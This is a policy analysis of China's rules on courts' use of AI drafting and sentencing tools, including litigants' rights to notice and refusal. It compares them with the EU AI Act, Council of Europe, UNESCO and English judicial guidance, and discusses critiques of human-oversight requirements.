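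Another aim of Article 6 is to make the process and results of AI use traceable. This implies courts should keep some record of what the software did, but the article gives the parties no right to see it.

China's general labelling rules for AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025, do not clearly require courts to tell litigants that AI helped draft a judgment. The rules build on regulations for companies that offer AI services to the public. They might cover a court chatbot, but a model that runs on a court's internal network and drafts text for judges is not a public service in the ordinary sense, and the parties receive the text as a judgment in the judge's name.

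### Whether other laws give litigants more

The Online Litigation Rules protect a litigant's choice of how to communicate with the court, but refusing an online hearing does not keep AI out of the case. A litigant can insist on a physical courtroom and paper documents, and the court can still scan the papers into its electronic file and have a model summarise them.

The Personal Information Protection Law looks more promising, because it is a statute and applies to state bodies. Article 24 applies when automated decision-making is used to make a decision that has a major effect on a person's rights. That person may ask for an explanation, and may refuse the decision if it was made solely by automated means.

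Litigants would struggle to use the right to refuse in Article 24 because it covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means. A court would reply that a human made the decision, since the judge read the draft and signed the judgment. The right would then apply only where the judge had handed over the decision completely, which Article 5 of the 2022 Opinions already forbids. Article 24 would still matter there, because the litigant could point to a breach of statute and not just of court policy.

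The provision on the right to an explanation does not contain the word "solely", so the right may apply more broadly. The law defines automated decision-making as using computer programs to analyse or assess information such as a person's habits, finances, health or credit, and to make decisions on that basis. Software that predicts a sentence from a defendant's history is closer to this definition than a model that drafts reasons in a contract dispute. A defendant could argue that the sentence resulted partly from the prediction and ask the court to explain it. The argument would be weak if the judge had departed from the prediction, and stronger if the judge had changed a planned sentence to match it.

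The same law requires anyone who processes personal information to tell people the purpose and method of the processing. State bodies have this duty too, unless a law or administrative regulation requires secrecy or says notice is unnecessary, or notice would obstruct their work. Case files contain personal information, so a litigant could argue that running the file through a language model is a processing method the court must disclose. This is probably the best statutory argument for notice. Even if it succeeded, a court might meet the duty with a general privacy statement covering all its software.

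The Supreme People's Court has endorsed a broader principle for AI used outside the courts. In its opinions of 7 September 2026 on disputes involving AI, it tells judges to protect individuals' right to know and right to choose in automated decisions, and it lists this among the basic principles for such cases. A bank or an online platform may therefore have to answer in court for failing to inform its customers about such decisions. The principle does not cover courts' own use of drafting software, although a litigant could fairly ask why judges should hold companies to a standard that courts do not apply to themselves.

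### What happens if the court says nothing

No national rule discussed here clearly requires a court to tell the parties that AI helped with their judgment, so they have little basis for a remedy if it doesn't. The 2022 Opinions are only policy and, as the University of Oxford notes, do not address non-compliance. The Judges Law provides sanctions for misconduct, but it is hard to discipline a judge for not disclosing AI use when no rule requires disclosure.

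An appeal on procedural grounds would also be difficult. Under the Civil Procedure Law, an appeal court sends a case back if the first court seriously violated procedure. The recognised examples include having an unlawfully composed panel, failing to remove a judge who should have withdrawn, and denying a party the chance to argue their case. Undisclosed use of AI is not on the list, but a party might try to bring it under one of these examples by arguing that software had in substance replaced the judge, or that the judgment relied on material the model had introduced and neither side had seen.

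Both arguments require proof of how the judge used the AI. Chinese courts keep records of their deliberations in a part of the file that is closed to the parties. An early draft or a log of the judge's requests to the AI would probably be there too, if the court kept it. Without a notice that AI was used, a litigant may not know there is a log to ask for.

In practice, the litigant has to challenge the judgment itself. In the earlier loan example, the guarantor's lawyer could see that the judgment cited the repealed Guarantee Law and appeal without knowing where the citation came from. An appeal would be harder if the AI's summary had left out a message in which the lender released the guarantor. The judgment would not mention the message, and the lawyer could not tell whether the judge had rejected it or never seen it.

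### What litigants must tell the court

Courts have been much stricter about disclosure by litigants and their lawyers than about their own. In 2025 the Xiamen Maritime Court, which hears shipping and trade disputes, noted in a case about whether an arbitration agreement was valid that the claimant's lawyer might have used AI to prepare a submission. Drawing on a 2025 guideline from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body, it held that anyone whose use of AI may materially affect the substance of a case must disclose it fully. According to the University of Oxford, the lawyer had to name the tools, state their purpose, identify the passages they had helped to produce, confirm that a qualified person had checked the result, and promise to follow the rules on data security and confidentiality.

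The court turned the ruling into trial guidelines in September 2025. These reportedly let litigants use AI but forbid them to use it to fabricate or alter evidence, and make them fully responsible for what they file. If litigants use AI on evidence, important facts or anything else that could affect the result, they must also disclose their input data and prompts and how they checked the output. This is a lot to ask, since a lawyer's prompts may reveal the weaknesses they see in their client's case.

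A less demanding duty now exists at national level. Southern Metropolis Daily's *最高法答南都* (2026) reports that Si Yanli, a deputy head of the Supreme People's Court's research office, explained it at the launch of the September 2026 opinions. Litigants who file AI-generated pleadings or case-search reports must first check the laws and cases in them, tell the court that they used AI, and answer for the accuracy of the content. They cannot escape responsibility by blaming an AI "hallucination", meaning content that a model has made up. The opinions' title limits them to disputes involving AI, but Si described the duty in general terms. Si's remarks also followed a 2025 judgment in an ordinary dispute, over shares held on another person's behalf, in which a court in Tongzhou, Beijing, criticised a lawyer for filing invented precedents.

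There are reasons to treat lawyers and judges differently. Lawyers have an interest in winning, and an invented precedent wastes the time of the judge and the opponent. Judges have no client and must give reasons, their decisions can be appealed, and they can be disciplined. But the Xiamen court relied on fairness, transparency and the integrity of proceedings, and these values are at stake whenever AI may affect the substance of a case. AI is at least as likely to do so when it drafts the court's reasons as when it drafts a lawyer's brief.

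### Whether courts should tell the parties

The main argument for disclosure is that it helps people find mistakes. If a lawyer knows that software summarised the evidence, they can compare the summary's likely sources with the judgment and ask on appeal about anything missing. The University of Oxford reports that the high court in Jiangsu has a platform that issues a deviation warning when a sentence differs from the predicted one by more than a fixed threshold. If a judge lengthens a sentence after such a warning, the defendant sees only the final sentence, so their lawyer cannot argue that the software compared the case with the wrong ones.

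Conflicts of interest are another reason to tell litigants when a judge has used AI. The Civil Procedure Law lets parties object to a judge, or a judge's assistant, who has a stake in the case. If a company that supplies a court's drafting tool sues a customer in that court, the customer can't raise the conflict without knowing that the judge used the tool and who built it.

One argument against requiring notice is that a judge who signs a judgment adopts its reasons, whoever first wrote them. Courts do not usually tell parties which paragraphs a judge's assistant drafted. The losing party can appeal unsound reasons without knowing who or what drafted them, and has no legitimate complaint about the origin of sound ones. A notice might also encourage hopeless appeals from people who would rather blame a machine than accept defeat. It could weaken judges' sense of responsibility too, if they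 came to treat "prepared with AI assistance" as a disclaimer.

These objections are strongest against a notice that says only that AI was used. In a court where most judges use the system, the same sentence would appear on most judgments and give the parties no useful information. A short statement of which functions the judge used, such as summarising evidence or drafting reasons, would give a lawyer something to check. It could add that the judge remains responsible for the whole text. The objection about unsound reasons also assumes that the fault is visible in the judgment, but evidence that a summary left out would not be visible there. There is therefore a fairly strong case for telling parties what the software did, but a weaker one for letting them forbid its use, because a veto by either side would deprive the other of whatever accuracy or speed the tool provides.

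Limited evidence suggests that public trust in judicial AI is low. Yicai reports a 2025 survey of Chinese internet users, by a research centre on the digital economy and law and other institutions, in which fewer than a fifth were willing to trust language models in the judicial field. Yicai gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question. Respondents who pictured AI deciding cases may have answered differently from those who pictured it helping with drafting. The survey also cannot show whether telling litigants about AI use would raise or lower trust.

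Yicai suggests that some of the distrust may come from people confusing AI-drafted reasons with AI-made decisions. Liu Zhuang thinks the best way to maintain public trust is to open courts to scrutiny, for instance by publishing more judgments, ideally all of them. Chinese courts put 19.2 million judgments online in 2020, about 5 million in 2023 and almost 11 million in 2025. Publication would let outsiders check the courts' reasoning, but they could not tell which judgments AI had helped to write. If courts marked those judgments, researchers could compare their error and appeal rates with those of other judgments. That would test the claims made for the technology far better than the courts' own figures on speed.

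The Supreme People's Court could settle the matter in the 2026 draft, but the points of agreement it reported from the November consultation did not include telling parties about AI or letting them refuse it.

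## How the Chinese rule compares with human-oversight rules elsewhere

Most rules on AI in courts call for human control, a phrase that covers three demands. A human must make the decision, a human must answer for it, and that human must have software and working conditions that allow a fair chance of catching errors. The third demand requires output a person can check, training, time and the freedom to disagree. A judge who signs forty drafts a day without reading them meets the first two demands, because the judge has legally decided those cases and must answer for them, but does not catch any errors.

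Article 5 of the 2022 Opinions is explicit about who decides a case and who is responsible for the decision. Its only provision for catching errors is the user's right to decline AI or stop using it. Article 6 adds that courts should explain an AI product's limits. Neither article mentions training, time for checking, or any test of whether judges notice mistakes.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has almost the opposite emphasis. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. Point 8 covers AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. A system that drafts a judgment's reasoning, as Shenzhen's does, would clearly fall under point 8.

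These duties don't apply to some court software. Recital 61 excludes purely ancillary administrative tasks that don't affect justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments. Article 6 also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only improve work a human has already completed. A supplier would have a weak argument that this exemption covers a model that drafts reasons for a decision the judge has already reached, because the court applies the law to the facts in its reasons.

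Deviation warnings are harder to classify. Article 6 can exempt software that detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, provided it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A private note to the judge after judgment might qualify, but a warning to the judge's superiors before the judge signs probably would not, because its purpose is to influence the result. The exemption also does not cover systems that profile people, as a tool that predicts sentences from defendants' histories probably does.

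Under Article 14, a high-risk system's design must let people oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (which the Act mentions by name), interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here would normally be the court and not the individual judge. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

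These duties apply to suppliers and court managers, two groups that China's judicial responsibility system largely leaves out. In the earlier loan example, a European regulator could ask whether the supplier had warned that the model might cite repealed laws, and whether the court had trained the judge to check. But the Act doesn't limit caseloads, so a court could argue that a training course counted as "support" even if its judges then had no time to apply what they had learned.

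The EU AI Act is weaker than Article 5 of the 2022 Opinions on human decision-making and judges' responsibility. Only recital 61 states that the final decision must remain a human activity, and recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. The Act leaves it to national law to determine who is responsible for a judgment.

The EU AI Act gives litigants more information than the Chinese rule does, but no right to refuse the use of AI. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them. This covers only natural persons, so a company in a contract dispute would have no such right. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. That would help a defendant whose sentence a judge had lengthened after a deviation warning, since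 the Chinese rules give the defendant no clear way to learn about the warning.

Courts do not yet have to meet most of these duties. The EU postponed the start date for high-risk systems like these from August 2026 to December 2027, as the Council of Europe notes in its annual report on AI tools in European courts. The delay covers the rules on classification and the duties in Articles 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter and may already formally apply, but it has little practical effect until the classification rules apply. As adopted in 2024, the Act also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. China's policy is weaker than the EU law but is already in operation.

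### Guidance written for judges

The Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE) advises the Council of Europe, a 46-state human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The CCJE planned to adopt its Opinion No. 29, on AI in the judicial process, at a meeting on 23–25 November 2026 (Council of Europe, *Second meeting of the Working Group to draft the CCJE Opinion*, 2026). On 30 November, *Ce se întâmplă dacă judecătorul îți soluționează dosarul cu ajutorul inteligenței artificiale* (Pușcaș, 2026) reported new Council of Europe standards that are almost certainly this opinion.

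The Council of Europe's *Opinion No. 29* says that AI may not replace the judge, even implicitly. This goes further than Article 5 of the Chinese rule, because "implicitly" could cover a judge who formally decides but in substance follows the machine. The opinion treats using AI to draft judgments and reasons as high-risk. It also says that only the judicial authority should approve tools, that judges must be free to refuse them, and that litigants must be able to verify how a court uses AI. Judges should take compulsory training, and those who use unapproved tools or misuse AI should face discipline. The opinion is advisory and is formally addressed to the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body.

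UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published its *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* in 2025. The guidelines are also voluntary and leave decisions to human judges. They recommend that courts be open about their use of AI and let people contest the decisions it informs. They differ from Article 5 mainly in covering court administrations as well as judges, and in recommending that a court assess whether it needs a tool before buying it.

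In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name. It does not recommend AI for legal analysis, the task Shenzhen built its system for. It also does not require judges to tell the parties that they used AI, since judges generally do not have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment.

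The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issued its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 9 October 2026. Scottish Legal News, in *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (2026), reports that the statement requires the judge responsible to review, verify and approve any AI-generated material. This is more demanding than the Chinese rule, which treats such material as a "reference". AI may not determine outcomes or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The judiciary has also piloted AI on lower-risk tasks, such as summarising and transcribing, to find out how much human checking they need. A steering group must assess each new product or use before it goes ahead.

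| Rule | Who decides | Who answers | What parties are told | Can parties refuse AI? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Opinions | Judge, panel or adjudication committee | "Ultimately" the decision-maker | No clear duty to tell them | Probably not the judge's own tools | Court policy, not law |
| EU AI Act | A human, but only a recital says so | Left to national law; suppliers and courts have their own duties | Individuals learn that AI assisted and can ask about its role | No | Yes, but mostly from December 2027 |
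| Opinion No. 29, as Pușcaș reports it | The judge, in substance as well as form | Judges, who may face discipline for misuse | Enough to verify how the court used AI | Judges may; no reported right for parties | No |
| UNESCO guidelines | A human judge | Judges and courts | That the court uses AI, and how | They may contest decisions; no general veto | No |
| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, England and Wales | The judge | The judge, fully | No general duty to tell them | No stated right | Guidance, though judges may use only approved tools |

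None of these rules clearly lets a litigant stop a judge from using AI. The closest is an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, which a Council of Europe commission adopted in 2018. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making* describes the charter's background. Its principle of "under user control" covers litigants as well as professionals. Courts should tell litigants if AI has processed their case, and litigants may object so that a court hears the case directly. A litigant who objects can therefore get a hearing before a human court, but that court may still use software. Article 5 does not draw this distinction because the Supreme People's Court did not say what its "users" may refuse.

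Litigants are also unlikely to learn that a judge used AI if the judge ignores a duty to tell them or has no such duty. In Brazil, only 5.5 per cent of judges systematically disclose their use of AI, according to official figures reported in December by Motta (2026) in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*. At a seminar that the Supreme People's Court organised in September 2026, Huang Meiling, an official of an intergovernmental institute on private law, said that parties should learn of AI's role and be able to challenge unreliable output. China Daily's *Experts stress key role of AI in judicial field* (2026) reports that another speaker, the president of Qatar's international court, questioned how much courts should disclose in their judgments.

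### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms in the way these policies require. They may follow bad advice or override good advice, and often cannot tell the difference. Green argues that oversight rules then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any doubt about its software by pointing to the person overseeing it. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that people can oversee it, then open its case to public review.

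The criticism fits the 2022 Opinions fairly well. Most of the articles promote AI, and Article 5 makes expanding AI's use easier to defend by promising that a judge will always decide. The Supreme People's Court made that promise without requiring evidence that judges catch AI errors. Its trial of Shenzhen's functions in other courts could still supply such evidence.

Green's claim about human ability is less secure. In the American experiment on debt cases, law students made fewer mistakes with an AI assistant that linked its recommendations to passages in the file, so people can evidently oversee some tools on some tasks. But this supports Green's demand for testing, because nobody could have learned it from a rule stating that a human decides. The experiment also doesn't show that a judge can check a long, persuasive draft without such links. *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI* (Gräsberg,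 2026) reports that Norway's bar association similarly warned in October 2026 that AI could sway judges through automation bias.

Spain's experience shows how hard it is to enforce an oversight rule. An instruction of 28 January 2026 from the council that governs Spain's judges requires "real, conscious, and effective" human control, according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT*. Judge Montalbán Losada, writing in *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial* (2026, with Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano), sees the main danger as assistance that becomes delegation without the judge noticing. But when the council fined a provincial judge €1,000 over a ruling with ChatGPT content, the offence was disclosing case information, as The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026) reports. Investigators can prove a leak from the text a judge pasted into a chatbot, but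 they would find it much harder to prove that a judge had not thought independently.

### The judge as a crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When oversight fails, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control, and this protects the technology. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left a confused crew to fly the plane. Much of the later blame fell on the pilots.

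Courts can create such a zone before they use any AI. Albania's reply in the CCJE's *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026) says that if a judge blindly followed a flawed suggestion, the error would be the judge's. It also says that Albanian judges have had little or no say in decisions about adopting AI tools, and that no courts there use them yet.

Defenders of Article 5 can reply that a judge is better able to override a machine than a pilot in an emergency. A judge has full legal power to disregard the machine and can usually reread the file or hold another hearing before deciding. The judge must also give reasons, which the losing party can challenge on appeal. Many operators of automated systems have none of these advantages, so it is fairer to hold a judge responsible than to blame someone who had seconds to react.

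This is a good reply for errors that a judge could reasonably find. Any lawyer can look up whether a cited law is still in force, for example. The reply is less convincing when a summary has left out a message buried in a long file, because the power to reject a summary is of little use to a judge who doesn't know what is missing. The pilots of Flight 447 also had authority over the aircraft but lacked an accurate picture of what was happening to it.

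Requiring judges to give reasons also protects litigants less when a model writes those reasons, especially if the suspected "echo of bias" is real. The appeal court can still correct legal errors, but a fluent draft may hide how little the judge considered the facts.

Elish's description does not fit China perfectly, though, because the judge may bear little of the blame. Many judges who miss an AI error will escape liability because they were not grossly negligent, and the supplier and the court's managers may escape it too. If an appeal comes too late or the error stays hidden, the litigant bears the loss. A stricter standard for judges would hold someone responsible, but it would also strengthen Elish's objection unless judges had the time and tools to check the AI's output.

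### What "the judge decides" means under court leaders

The reply to Elish also depends on judges being free to use their power to disregard the machine. In England, a judge can normally issue a judgment without a court president reviewing it first, and higher courts correct mistakes on appeal. In China, the adjudication committee can overrule the judges who heard a case, and court leaders review a large share of cases. So although Article 5 keeps software from replacing the judge or panel, it does not make a trial judge independent of superiors who may have their own software.

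European safeguards would also work differently in Chinese courts. The standards Pușcaș describes leave the approval of AI tools to the judicial authority, which in Europe helps keep ministries out of judges' work. In China, the court leaders who approve a tool may also supervise the judges who use it. A judge's freedom to refuse AI would then matter more than in England, but it would be harder to exercise if the court's president had made using the tool part of the court's performance targets.

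Piñeiro Vilas, another contributor to the bulletin by Montalbán Losada and colleagues, proposes adding "cognitive independence", a judge's real ability to form their own view, to the usual idea of judicial independence. For a Chinese judge, that ability depends on the draft on the screen, the deviation warning, and the superior who may ask about both.

One advantage of supervision is that a court leader who reads the judgment may notice an error that a tired judge missed. An English judge sitting alone has no second reader before the judgment is issued. But the court leader needs to examine the evidence independently. If the leader only compares the judgment with output from the system that helped draft it, both may contain the same error, and the leader will take their agreement as confirmation.
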